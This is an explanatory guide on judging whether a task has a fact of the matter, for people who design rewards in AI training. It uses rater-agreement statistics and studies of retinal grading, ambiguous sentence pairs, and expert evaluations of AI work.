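# How to tell whether a task has a fact of the matter, using rater agreement and outcomes

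## What it means for a task to have a fact of the matter

A task has a fact of the matter when one answer is correct regardless of what the people judging it think. Counting the people in a room has a fact of the matter, but deciding whether sardines taste good doesn't. The distinction matters to people who train AI systems because training needs a score for each answer. Whoever designs the score needs better checking if a correct answer exists but is hard to check, and has to decide whose judgement counts if the answer depends on what people value.

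Many tasks are harder to place than sardines. It helps to take a few and ask what would make an answer wrong.

A grader looks at a photograph of the back of a diabetic patient's eye and assigns one of five grades of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. The grader may mistake a speck of dust on the lens for a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. That is a factual error, because the vessel either bulges or doesn't. But the grader may also call an eye "moderate" when colleagues using the same scale would call it "severe". In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade images separately and then discuss the disputed ones. The specialists repeatedly disagreed over dust and lens artifacts. They also disagreed over where one grade ended and the next began, because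 the written definitions left some cases unclear until the specialists agreed on tighter ones.

When readers are asked to pick the better of two short stories, a reader who skips the last page has made a mistake. But if two people read both stories carefully and still choose differently, it is hard to name anything either of them got wrong.

Suppose a friend advises someone on whether to take a job. The advice is bad if it misstates the salary or overlooks that the firm is about to go bankrupt. It is also bad if it rests on the friend's own ambition when the person asking would rather be home by five. Salary and solvency are facts about the employer, but how much an evening at home is worth is up to the person asking, so someone else with the same offer could rightly get the opposite advice.

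### Three places to put a task

A task, or part of one, has an *independent fact* when the correct answer does not depend on anyone's response to it, as in the microaneurysm example. It has a *shared standard* when a community's responses determine the correct answer, just as a banknote is money because people accept it as money. It has a *personal standard* when each person's own responses determine the correct answer for that person.

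Shared standards are easy to mistake for facts, because an individual can be wrong about either. Some of the specialists in the retinal study recommended referral for any fatty deposit within two disc diameters of the centre of vision (a disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head, used as a unit of distance on the retina), but the study's protocol set the limit at one. The specialists differed because they were applying different rules, not because anyone had misread a photograph, and they resolved the difference by going back to the protocol.

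Plato's *Euthyphro* illustrates the difference between an independent fact and a standard. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and only those, but disagree about whether the gods love an act because it is pious or it is pious because they love it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes a modern version by the philosopher Crispin Wright, who calls this direction of explanation the "order of determination". Good judges report a microaneurysm, which is an independent fact, because one is there, whereas under a standard an item has the quality because suitable judges respond to it in a certain way under suitable conditions.

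The mention of suitable conditions matters because people can make mistakes even in matters of taste. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, imagines Bob, who thinks Grace Kelly prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. Looking at a picture of her could correct him. Olivia and Felicity, by contrast, both know the work of Matisse and Picasso well, but one prefers Matisse and the other Picasso, and neither seems to have anything to learn that would change her mind. Kölbel calls this a faultless disagreement, in which one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, treats the possibility of such disagreement as one of the main everyday reasons for thinking that taste and comedy lack objectivity. Whether any disagreement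 is strictly faultless remains contested, but people do act on the distinction, for example by counting again when they disagree about how many people are in a room.

### Hard to verify is not the same as evaluative

A *hard-to-verify* task has an independent fact that is difficult or slow to check. An *evaluative* task has an answer that depends on a shared or personal standard of value. A task can be hard to verify without being evaluative, such as predicting whether an employer will still exist in three years, which nobody can check today. It can also be evaluative but easy to check, such as saying whether someone likes sugar in their tea, because you can ask them.

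Checking whether two mathematical answers are equivalent can be difficult, but it requires no value judgment. Equivalent expressions can look so different that a simple program fails to match them. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, gathered 168 instances in which a rule-based checking program and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer was equivalent to the reference answer. Human labels matched o3's judgment in 94% of them.

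Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, draws a similar line with information theory. Take all the uncertainty about what the right output is, and ask what share of it the prompt removes. Majumdar calls that share the reliability ceiling, R*, and splits the remainder in two:

1 − R* = δr + δu

The resolvable gap, δr, comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, so more context could close it. Medical diagnosis has only this kind of gap, since more tests can help. The subjective gap, δu, comes from information that has no determinate value, and no model can close it. Creative writing and open-ended advice have this kind of gap.

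This matches intuition fairly well for the eye and the short story, but less well for the job advice. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable context, and by the same reasoning the adviser can ask whether the person wants to be home by five. The advice stays subjective only on points that the person asking has not settled either. Applying the scheme also requires knowing whether the missing information has a determinate value, which is the hard part. As evidence, Majumdar notes that top scores on most AI writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum. But so have scores on some question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions, so a plateau may come from badly posed questions as well as from taste.

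One task can contain parts of both kinds. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives the example of an instruction that sets a word limit and also calls for vivid language. A program can count the words, but a reader has to judge whether the language is vivid. The paper's system judges each criterion separately, with the help of executed code, and uses the graded qualities only to break ties between responses that satisfy the same number of hard rules. In the retinal photograph, the lesions similarly need to be judged separately from the boundary between grades.

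### Reward, and what goes wrong when a task is in the wrong place

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response and receives a numerical score, called the *reward*. Training then adjusts the model slightly so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this stage of training, distinguishes two sources of reward. A deterministic program can compute it, for instance by comparing a final answer with a known solution or by running software tests. Where no program can do this, developers use a *reward model*, a second model trained on human preferences or labels to predict how good people would find a response.

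Reward models commonly learn from pairs. A rater sees two responses, A and B, and chooses one. Training then adjusts the scores r so that the following formula fits the choices:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 70% of raters choose A over B, the formula fits when A scores about 0.85 more than B. That gap is the same whether the other 30% misread a fact or like a different sort of story, so the designer can't tell which it was from the reward and has to know already.

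A designer who treats the choice between two stories as factual would naturally take the panel's favourite as the correct answer and dismiss readers who preferred the other story as careless, perhaps deleting their ratings. The model then learns one group's taste as though it were correctness, and further ratings from the same panel would only confirm the result. Standard advice, such as the recommendation in *What Broke & Why* to make a task verifiable wherever possible, encourages designers to treat such choices as factual. The advice is sensible for a fact that is hard to check, but for a story it risks replacing the question with one that a program can answer, such as whether the story has the right length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise cautions that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

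That harm is an inference from how reward works. For the opposite mistake there are measurements. If the designer treats a factual task as evaluative, the reward goes to whatever raters approve of, including their errors. Krause and colleagues compared the majority vote of their three retina specialists with the grades that the same three reached after discussion. The vote missed 11.9% of the cases of moderate or worse disease that the discussion found. A model that earned its reward by matching the vote would earn it for missing those cases too. (The discussed grades are still the opinion of three people looking at photographs, so the true error rate of the vote could be higher or lower.)

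Replacing the human raters with a language model does not remove the problem. For open-ended tasks without simple right or wrong answers, developers increasingly have a model judge each response against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. Training then depends heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a question about the probability of preventing an infection. The evidence supplied with the question contained no prevention trials and gave no such probability. An answer that made the factual error of inferring a probability of zero still scored higher on the rubric than one that kept to the evidence. This single case does not show how often rubrics reward such errors.

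### "Verifiable" and "non-verifiable" in current training reports

Developers who described their training in 2026 often sorted tasks into two groups. The AI company StepFun, for example, divided them into verifiable and non-verifiable tasks in two reports. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, defines verifiable tasks as those where the team can reliably assess objective correctness, and non-verifiable tasks as open-ended ones where "ground truth is absent". *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) makes the same split but doesn't call the non-verifiable tasks subjective. It describes only how the team scores them, with a reward model that compares each response against a fixed reference. This division works as long as readers remember that it concerns whether the team can check an answer. The word "absent" blurs that a little, because a truth can be absent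 from a dataset and still exist.

Other work defines non-verifiable tasks by their content. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when one can measure correctness against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable when the evaluation criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. This merges having a ground truth with being able to check it. A diagnosis that only next year's scan can confirm has a ground truth and is not subjective, but nobody can check it yet, so it fits neither category well. It would most likely go to human raters, and training would then treat it like a question of style. Aggarwal and colleagues do better by separating easy-to-verify, hard-to-verify and non-verifiable tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who write test tasks, avoids the issue by recommending that they reject anything with subjective grading, such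 as "make this game more fun".

StepFun's own rewards show that tasks in the non-verifiable category can still involve questions of fact. In both reports, a response with fabricated citations gets no reward, even on open-ended tasks, and whether a cited paper exists is a question of fact, not preference.

In medicine, too, a task can be called subjective even when many of the errors in it are about matters of fact. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* describes the reading of retinal images as "inherently subjective". But when Krause and colleagues traced the errors in the majority grades of three ophthalmologists, they found that 36% came from missed microaneurysms, 20% from artifacts, and 16% from disputes over whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. All of these concern what is physically on the retina.

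### Why agreement alone cannot place a task

Raters can agree or disagree on a task whether or not it has a fact of the matter, so their agreement can't be used to test for one. Agreement is still a reasonable way to filter out unreliable questions, and StepFun's team did something similar for STEP3-VL-10B. To make sure that training questions were checkable, they had a language model verify each one four separate times and kept only the questions on which all four passes agreed.

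| | Raters mostly agree | Raters often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent fact** | How many people are in a small room | How much of a retina has lost its blood supply |
| **No independent fact** | Whether fresh milk tastes better than sour milk | Whether sardines are tasty |

The retinal example in the grid comes from *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (Riotto, Tsai and colleagues, 2025). The graders outlined the areas of retina without blood flow and reached an agreement score of only 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on severity grades was poor at first but reached 0.91 after eight weekly meetings to resolve their differences (the paper's discussion gives 0.98). The scores for area and severity come from different statistics, so the comparison is rough, but the graders agreed much better on a scale that rests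 partly on convention than on a physical area that a perfect instrument could measure.

Raters can also agree on a mistake. The specialists in the 2017 study discussed only images on which at least one of them had dissented, so they would not have caught a lesion that all three had missed. Agreement about how milk tastes may show only that people have a similar sense of taste. Socrates and Euthyphro agreed about every case, but that did not help them determine whether the gods were detecting piety or creating it.

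Placing a task therefore requires four signals. Agreement is how closely raters' answers match when they judge the same items separately. Convergence under scrutiny is whether raters move towards one answer after examining the evidence and each other's reasons. Persistence under full information is whether they would still disagree if they all knew every relevant fact and made no slips. Resolution is a later event or measurement that shows which answer was correct, such as a follow-up scan or the new employer's bankruptcy.

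## Making the question precise before counting disagreement

All four signals depend on the raters answering the same question, and often they aren't. In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James described a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the far side. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel always keeps its belly towards him. The philosopher Chalmers uses the case in *Verbal Disputes* to introduce disputes in which both sides agree about the facts and differ only over the words for them.

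A question is *underspecified* if raters read it in different ways. Two raters can give opposite answers on every item, and each can be right about the question they answered. A designer has to deal with this first because it can look like another kind of disagreement in later tests. A rater who takes "good summary" to mean "short summary" will probably do so again next week, so repeating the ratings would show a stable difference that looks like taste. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey of rater disagreement, adds that people's readings of ambiguous language can vary with the groups they belong to. A split between older and younger raters may then look like a clash of values when the groups only understood a phrase differently.

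### What happens when the ambiguity goes away

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs, of which 35.2% are ambiguous. Raters decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When the first sentence was "John and Anna are married" and the second was "John and Anna are not a couple", four of nine crowdworkers chose "contradiction" and five chose "neither".

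For each ambiguous pair, the workers first chose one label for the pair as it stood. They then saw only the ambiguous sentence and three candidate paraphrases, and marked the ones it could mean. Usually two of the paraphrases were real readings and the third was a distractor. The researchers made the distractor by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and back, which produced a close but often slightly wrong paraphrase. Finally, the workers labelled the pair again with each paraphrase in place of the ambiguous sentence.

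Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.12 on the original pairs to 0.67 on the reworded pairs. When the rewording specified that John and Anna were married "to each other", all nine workers judged the pair a contradiction.

The middle step helps explain the change. Workers accepted the real readings 96.7% of the time, and on average 93.7% of them accepted every real reading of a sentence. Most individuals could see both meanings but had to pick one when they could give only a single label. They also accepted the distractor 46.7% of the time, so part of the 96.7% may come from workers accepting readings too readily. The researchers chose these pairs for their ambiguity, so a designer can't infer from the experiment how much of the disagreement on an ordinary task has the same cause.

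### How common the problem is among raters of AI answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined samples from two datasets in which people had preferred different AI responses to the same prompt. They attributed 20% of the disagreements in one dataset and 22% in the other to an underspecified prompt. For example, one user had written "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One response described itself in the first person as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Differences over length played a part in 38% and 44% of disagreements, and errors in 14% and 24%, though a disagreement could have several causes. Unclear prompts may account for more than a fifth of disagreements, because some disputes about length are also disputes about who was asking and how much they wanted to know.

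Zhang and colleagues had to infer the causes of disagreement, but Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, had raters review their own disagreements. Three raters had each described the main toxic implication of each Reddit comment. One comment, about an earthquake in Turkey, implied both that Muslim Turks had come to harm and that President Erdogan had behaved badly. The raters chose different implications and later accepted that all their answers were correct. Before the review, all three had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the trait. After they corrected slips and set aside disagreements where they accepted every answer as correct, the figure was at least 72% for every trait. The review covered only 47 English comments, and people may be lenient when they judge their own disagreements.

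A much larger set of medical ratings suggests how much disagreement clearer questions could remove. In HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions, physicians judge whether a response meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. If better prompts brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, about three in ten of all the disagreements would go away. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the unclear prompts differ from the others in no other way that affects disagreement. The categories also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so they are poor predictors of whether two physicians will disagree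 on a particular case.

### Rewording a question, step by step

Suppose a hospital is training a model to summarise patients' records and asks raters, "Is this a good summary?" The designer starts by listing what raters might take that to mean. Some will check accuracy or completeness, while others will reward a summary that reads well. A doctor may look for the reasoning behind a diagnosis, which a nurse on a night shift may not need. The designer can bring out these readings by asking two raters who disagree to restate their dispute without the word "good". If they then have nothing left to argue about, they were disagreeing about what the word meant, not about the summary.

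Another way is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare with the usual forced choice. Imagine ten raters who all think that both "yes" and "no" are defensible. If they have to pick one, they may split six to four and look like two camps, although they all hold the same view. Guerdan and colleagues express this for each item as

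O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who would endorse each set of answers after careful thought, E describes their slips, and F describes how they choose when allowed only one answer. The designer sees only O, the forced choices, and can't infer θ without knowing something about E and F.

With the readings listed, the designer picks one and fixes four things.

| | Left open by "Is this a good summary?" | Fixed in the new version |
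|---|---|---|
| **Audience** | Doctor, nurse, patient or billing office | A nurse who has not met the patient |
| **Purpose** | Treatment, record-keeping or explanation | Looking after the patient on the next shift |
| **Standard** | Any mixture of accuracy, coverage and style | Nothing missing or wrong that could lead to unsafe care |
| **Information allowed** | The summary alone, or the full record too | Both, so that raters can spot omissions |

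The question becomes "Does this summary let a nurse on the next shift act safely?" Raters can now check the record to see whether the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, but the hospital still has to set a standard for how much risk counts as safe.

Raters then judge the same summaries under the new wording, and the designer compares agreement under the two wordings. Assigning raters at random to one wording is better than having the same people use both, because they may remember their earlier answers. If agreement rises, at least some of the disagreement probably came from the wording. If it doesn't change, the raters differ over something else, and the designer has to use the later tests to find out what. Agreement can also fall, because raters who all approved of a fluent summary may split once they have to decide whether a missing dose matters.

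Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tried something similar on questions that people put to chatbots. They added invented details about the person asking, in the form of follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one such detail was that the person had high blood pressure. They list details that questions often lack, including the asker's expertise and intent, the intended audience and the desired length. Agreement among human judges was between 66% and 71% without the added details and rose by roughly 3 to 9 percentage points with them, though only the largest gain was statistically significant. Agreement among language models acting as judges rose by about 3 to 11 points.

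The context could also change which model's responses judges preferred. Given the same responses from two 2024 models, the model judges favoured Gemini-1.5-Flash without context and GPT-4o with it. Human judges switched to GPT-4o only when the two models had also received the context and written new responses.

### Finding the items that need context and those that need rules

Some of the ambiguity is in the items rather than the question. *From Disagreement to Understanding*, a 2025 paper on sentence-pair tasks like AmbiEnt's, distinguishes ambiguous content from instructions that don't cover a case, a problem that clearer instructions can often fix. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked each rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score, so that the ratings would show which remedy an item needs. They call it *ambiguity* when the ranges are wide, because individual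 raters are unsure, and *disagreement* when the ranges are narrow but in different places, because raters are sure but differ.

The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. For disagreement, overlap alone won't do, because wide ranges overlap by accident. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method therefore subtracts the overlap that chance would produce:

agreement of rater i with rater j = (length of overlap ÷ width of i's range) − width of j's range

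If one rater accepts 0.2 to 0.4 and another accepts 0.3 to 0.5, half of each range overlaps the other and each range is 0.2 wide, so their agreement is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the second range moves to 0.7 to 0.9, the ranges no longer overlap and the agreement is −0.2, which is worse than chance. The disagreement score is the sum of each rater's agreement with the others, averaged across raters, with the sign reversed.

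Chen and Zhang tested the method by having crowdworkers rate 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity, with five workers rating each item. For *context*, new workers saw an example sentence for each word, which could show that "bank" meant a riverbank, or the comment that a Wikipedia editor was replying to. For *deliberation*, separate workers discussed the items and wrote general guidelines, which the researchers added to the instructions for another set of raters. The experiment therefore measured the guidelines' effect on people who had not taken part in the discussion.

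Context reduced ambiguity in the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement in the most disputed tenth by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Each tenth contains only five items, and the highest of 50 noisy scores would tend to fall on a second measurement anyway. That tendency probably doesn't fully explain the reductions, because the other remedy produced no significant fall when new raters tried it on the same items.

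Context and guidelines helped less when the researchers applied them to every item. Context raised average disagreement by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments, though neither increase met the researchers' threshold for significance. Guidelines had no significant effect on either average. On the most disputed word pairs, guidelines reduced disagreement between raters but made individual raters less certain. Chen and Zhang suspect that the guidelines gave people more to consider, which made pairs they had judged confidently seem ambiguous.

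### When a sharper question is a different question

One guideline from those discussions was that antonyms, such as light and dark, are similar. This rule settles arguments about antonyms, but the resulting agreement shows only that raters can follow it, not how similar people find the two words. Making a question precise can create agreement by replacing it with an easier question.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) showed how much detailed criteria can raise agreement. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The group that answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" reached a kappa of 0.20, while the group with detailed criteria for hate speech reached 0.78. The third group had only a short definition and reached 0.15, so a definition by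 itself did not improve agreement.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that detailed guidelines get people to apply a specified belief instead of their own. This is useful to a company that needs its moderators to enforce one policy. But the rise in agreement to 0.78 is not evidence that there is an independent fact about what is hateful. The guidelines gave the raters a shared standard, much as the study protocol did for the retina specialists who disagreed about referrals.

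Even a checklist drawn directly from a rule can change the answers. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Some people judged whether an item broke the code. Others, who had not seen the code, said whether each of three features was present, such as high sugar content in a meal, and the researchers counted any of the three as a violation. The second method produced more violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs. The results still differed when the researchers told the second group what the judgments were for. Replacing "does this meal break the policy?" with "is it high in sugar?" therefore changes the question, even when the policy forbids meals that are high in sugar.

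Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, object more broadly that strict guidelines make a task rigid, and that forcing a consensus, for example by majority voting, produces artificial data. But the AmbiEnt results show that vague questions also mislead. The AmbiEnt rewordings are trustworthy because the workers recognised them as possible meanings of the original sentence.

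A designer can apply the same check by asking the people who posed the question whether the new wording is what they meant. They should answer before seeing the agreement scores, so that a high score doesn't sway them. Including a close but wrong wording, like the distractors in AmbiEnt, also helps, because someone who accepts that too may be accepting anything plausible.

Concrete cases make the check harder to pass by accident. The hospital could tighten its question further, to "Does the summary list every current medicine and allergy?", and raters with the full record would probably agree on almost every item. The designer can then show the nurses a summary that lists all of these but omits the patient's fall the night before. If they call it a bad summary, the new question is not the one they wanted answered. If the nurses accept a wording that the doctors reject, the hospital started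 with two questions, and raters should answer them separately.

Sometimes the people who asked a question will reject every precise version of it. Someone who wants to know which of two short stories is better may not accept "which has fewer clichés?" or any other substitute. Raters should then answer the original question, and the designer should apply the next test to their disagreement.

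## Measuring how far raters agree

Once raters are answering the same question, the simplest way to measure their agreement is to count how often they give the same answer. Suppose two nurses judge whether each of 100 patient summaries is safe to use on the next shift. If they give the same verdict on 90 of them, their *percentage agreement* is 90%. With more than two raters, the usual method is to average the figure across all pairs.

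Raters will sometimes agree even if they guess. Two nurses who tossed coins would give the same verdict on about 50 of the 100 summaries. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement that would result if each rater kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an invented example in which obstetricians sort 20 recordings of unborn babies' heart rates into normal and abnormal. One obstetrician calls 30% of them abnormal, another calls 45% abnormal, and the two agree on 85%. Pe is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

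*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to any number of raters. It calculates the agreement expected by chance from everyone's pooled answers, so different people can rate different items. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing ratings, and on an ordered or numerical scale it can count ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

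For numerical scores, the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, distinguish two versions, where each σ² is a variance:

ICC for agreement = σ²item / (σ²item + σ²rater + σ²error)

ICC for consistency = σ²item / (σ²item + σ²error)

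The rater term is the variation in how lenient raters are. A rater who always scores one point below everyone else lowers agreement but not consistency. Consistency is enough if a reward depends only on which of two responses each rater scored higher, but the designer needs agreement if the reward depends on whether a score passes a fixed mark.

As a rule of thumb, Cohen's kappa suits two raters and unordered categories, and Fleiss' kappa suits more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha suits ordered categories or incomplete data, and the ICC suits numerical scores. Percentage agreement should accompany any of these, because a chance-corrected figure can be hard to interpret alone.

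### When one answer is rare

Suppose the two nurses judge two batches of 100 summaries. Half the summaries in the first batch are unsafe, but only about a tenth of those in the second.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| **Both say "safe"** | 45 | 85 |
| **Only the first nurse says "safe"** | 5 | 5 |
| **Only the second nurse says "safe"** | 5 | 5 |
| **Both say "unsafe"** | 45 | 5 |
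| **Percentage agreement** | 90% | 90% |
| **Agreement expected by chance** | 50% | 82% |
| **Kappa** | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The nurses agree equally often on both batches, but kappa falls by almost half. When nearly everything is safe, two people who mostly say "safe" will agree often by chance, so their agreement can't exceed chance by much. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give a more extreme case in which two raters both say "yes" to the same 90 of 100 items and disagree on the other 10. Kappa is −0.05 despite 90% agreement. Fleiss' kappa has the same problem, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the same warning about all kappa-like measures.

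Shankar and Bangdiwala treat this as a flaw and recommend a different coefficient, the B-statistic, which is 0.81 for the first batch and 0.88 for the second. But the low kappa also reflects weaker agreement on unsafe summaries, which the hospital should care about. When one nurse calls a summary unsafe, the other agrees 90% of the time in the first batch and only 50% of the time in the second, yet the B-statistic is higher for the second. The designer can report agreement on each answer separately instead of looking for a better single number. PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening software* (2016), a guide for England's retinal screening programme, advises never reporting kappa without the table of grades behind it.

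A correlation can be uninformative when almost all the ratings are the same. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two researchers watched videos of simulated robots and rated how naturally they moved. For one set of humanoid robots, 70 of the 73 ratings were zero, so the researchers could not compute an informative correlation even though the ratings were almost unanimous.

### When a reliable average hides disagreement

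Now suppose 50 readers each score the same short stories, and any two readers' scores correlate at only 0.2. The readers clearly differ a great deal, but their average score for each story can still be very reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when single raters correlate at r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 50 and r = 0.2, this is 10 / 10.8, or 0.93.

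Averaging shrinks the variation that readers don't share. If the total variation in one reader's scores is 1, 0.2 comes from the stories and 0.8 from that reader's taste, mood and slips. In an average of 50 readers, the story part is still 0.2, but the rest falls to 0.8 / 50 = 0.016, so the stories account for 0.2 / 0.216 = 0.93 of the variation. A second panel of 50 similar readers would therefore produce nearly the same ranking. But a single reader's scores would correlate at only about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with the average of a very large panel.

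So 0.93 shows that the panel is large enough to measure its average opinion. It does not show that individual readers share a standard, although some research on attractive faces has treated such figures as evidence that raters do. A designer who trains a model on the average would get a stable reward that matches many individual readers' opinions poorly.

Papers don't always make clear whether an ICC describes a single rater or an average of several. In the standard notation, a 1 after the comma, as in ICC(2,1), means a single rater, and a k means an average. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), on marking students' answers, reports ICC(3,k) values from 0.586 to 0.957 and calls them mostly good to excellent. If each average comes from three markers, the lowest value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.32 between single markers. The students' total scores also remained stable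 when markers disagreed about individual criteria, probably because adding up criteria cancels differences, as averaging markers does.

### How far expert graders of AI work agree

Several recent evaluations of AI models report how far their human experts agreed. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare work products from their own occupations, such as slide decks and spreadsheets, without telling them which came from a model and which from a human expert. *MKA* (2026) covers similar professional work but gives graders a checklist for each task. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests operational planning, and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts the medical test HealthBench for Japan.

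| Evaluation | Who judged | What they judged | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Three domain experts | Whether work on 50 tasks met each criterion | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Two physicians | 911 rubric items | Not given here | 0.51 |
| *MA-Bench* | Four experts | 190 pass-or-fail items | Not given here | 0.42 |
| GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Experts in each occupation | Which work product was better | 70.8% | At most about 0.42 (estimate) |
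| HealthBench (Borgohain and Mariathas) | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Whether a response met a criterion | 77.5% | About 0.36 (estimate) |

Both estimates come from the published percentages. HealthBench's physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23², or 65%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.681 between the physicians, which we can use to check the result. Macro-F1 is the average of their agreement on "met" and on "not met". When two raters say "met" equally often, kappa is twice the macro-F1 minus 1, which is also 0.36. In GDPval, a tie counts as half an agreement with a win or a loss. Two graders who guessed wins, losses and ties at the same rates would agree at least 50% of the time, so kappa can't be much above 0.42.

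GDPval and MKA use the same formula for percentage agreement and both employ experts on professional work, so the gap between them probably comes mainly from the questions the experts were asked. MKA's criteria state the expected value or the allowed tolerance, and the agreement study focused on important factual, quantitative and structural requirements. GDPval's graders had to weigh correctness against style, format and relevance. MKA's checklist writers had already decided what mattered, so the 99.8% agreement shows that experts can apply those decisions consistently. It doesn't show that they would agree on which piece of work is better.

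Agreement also depends on which items the raters see. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a human's. A designer could raise measured agreement by including more bad work, without changing how the experts judge each item.

One other comparison kept the raters the same and changed the question. The ratings of the two researchers who watched the robot videos correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task but at 0.54 on whether it moved naturally. This fits the idea that completion is closer to a fact than natural movement is, but two raters are too few to confirm it.

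For comparison, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2023 study in which people judging chatbot answers agreed more than 80% of the time. That study used different questions and raters, so its higher agreement does not mean that raters have become less consistent.

### Agreement without a fact, and disagreement with one

Raters can agree closely just because they follow the same written convention. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts classified information sources using editorial standards written by others. Krippendorff's alpha for the type of source was 0.83, but different standards could have produced different labels and the same alpha. Shared training has a similar effect. The retinal graders in the study by Riotto and colleagues agreed much better after eight weekly meetings.

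Raters can also agree because they respond to the same surface cue. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but left the writing style unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised a model and shared an opinion of it could have agreed for that reason, though nothing shows that they did.

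A shared misunderstanding has the same effect. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a platform for grading statements extracted from text, warns that graders may all misread a guideline in the same way, so the platform doesn't use kappa to decide whether a statement belongs in the final dataset. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people graded students' exam answers with an ICC of 0.949, and the paper concludes that their grades are a "reliable and valid reference standard". The ICC supports "reliable" but not "valid", which would require comparing the grades with other evidence, such as the results of running the students' commands.

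In the other direction, raters may disagree about a fact because the case is difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists reading breast biopsies, in which agreement was 75.3% overall and 48% for atypia, a borderline category. The cells on the slide are the same for every pathologist. (Some of the disagreement may still concern where the category begins, as it did with the grades of retinal disease.)

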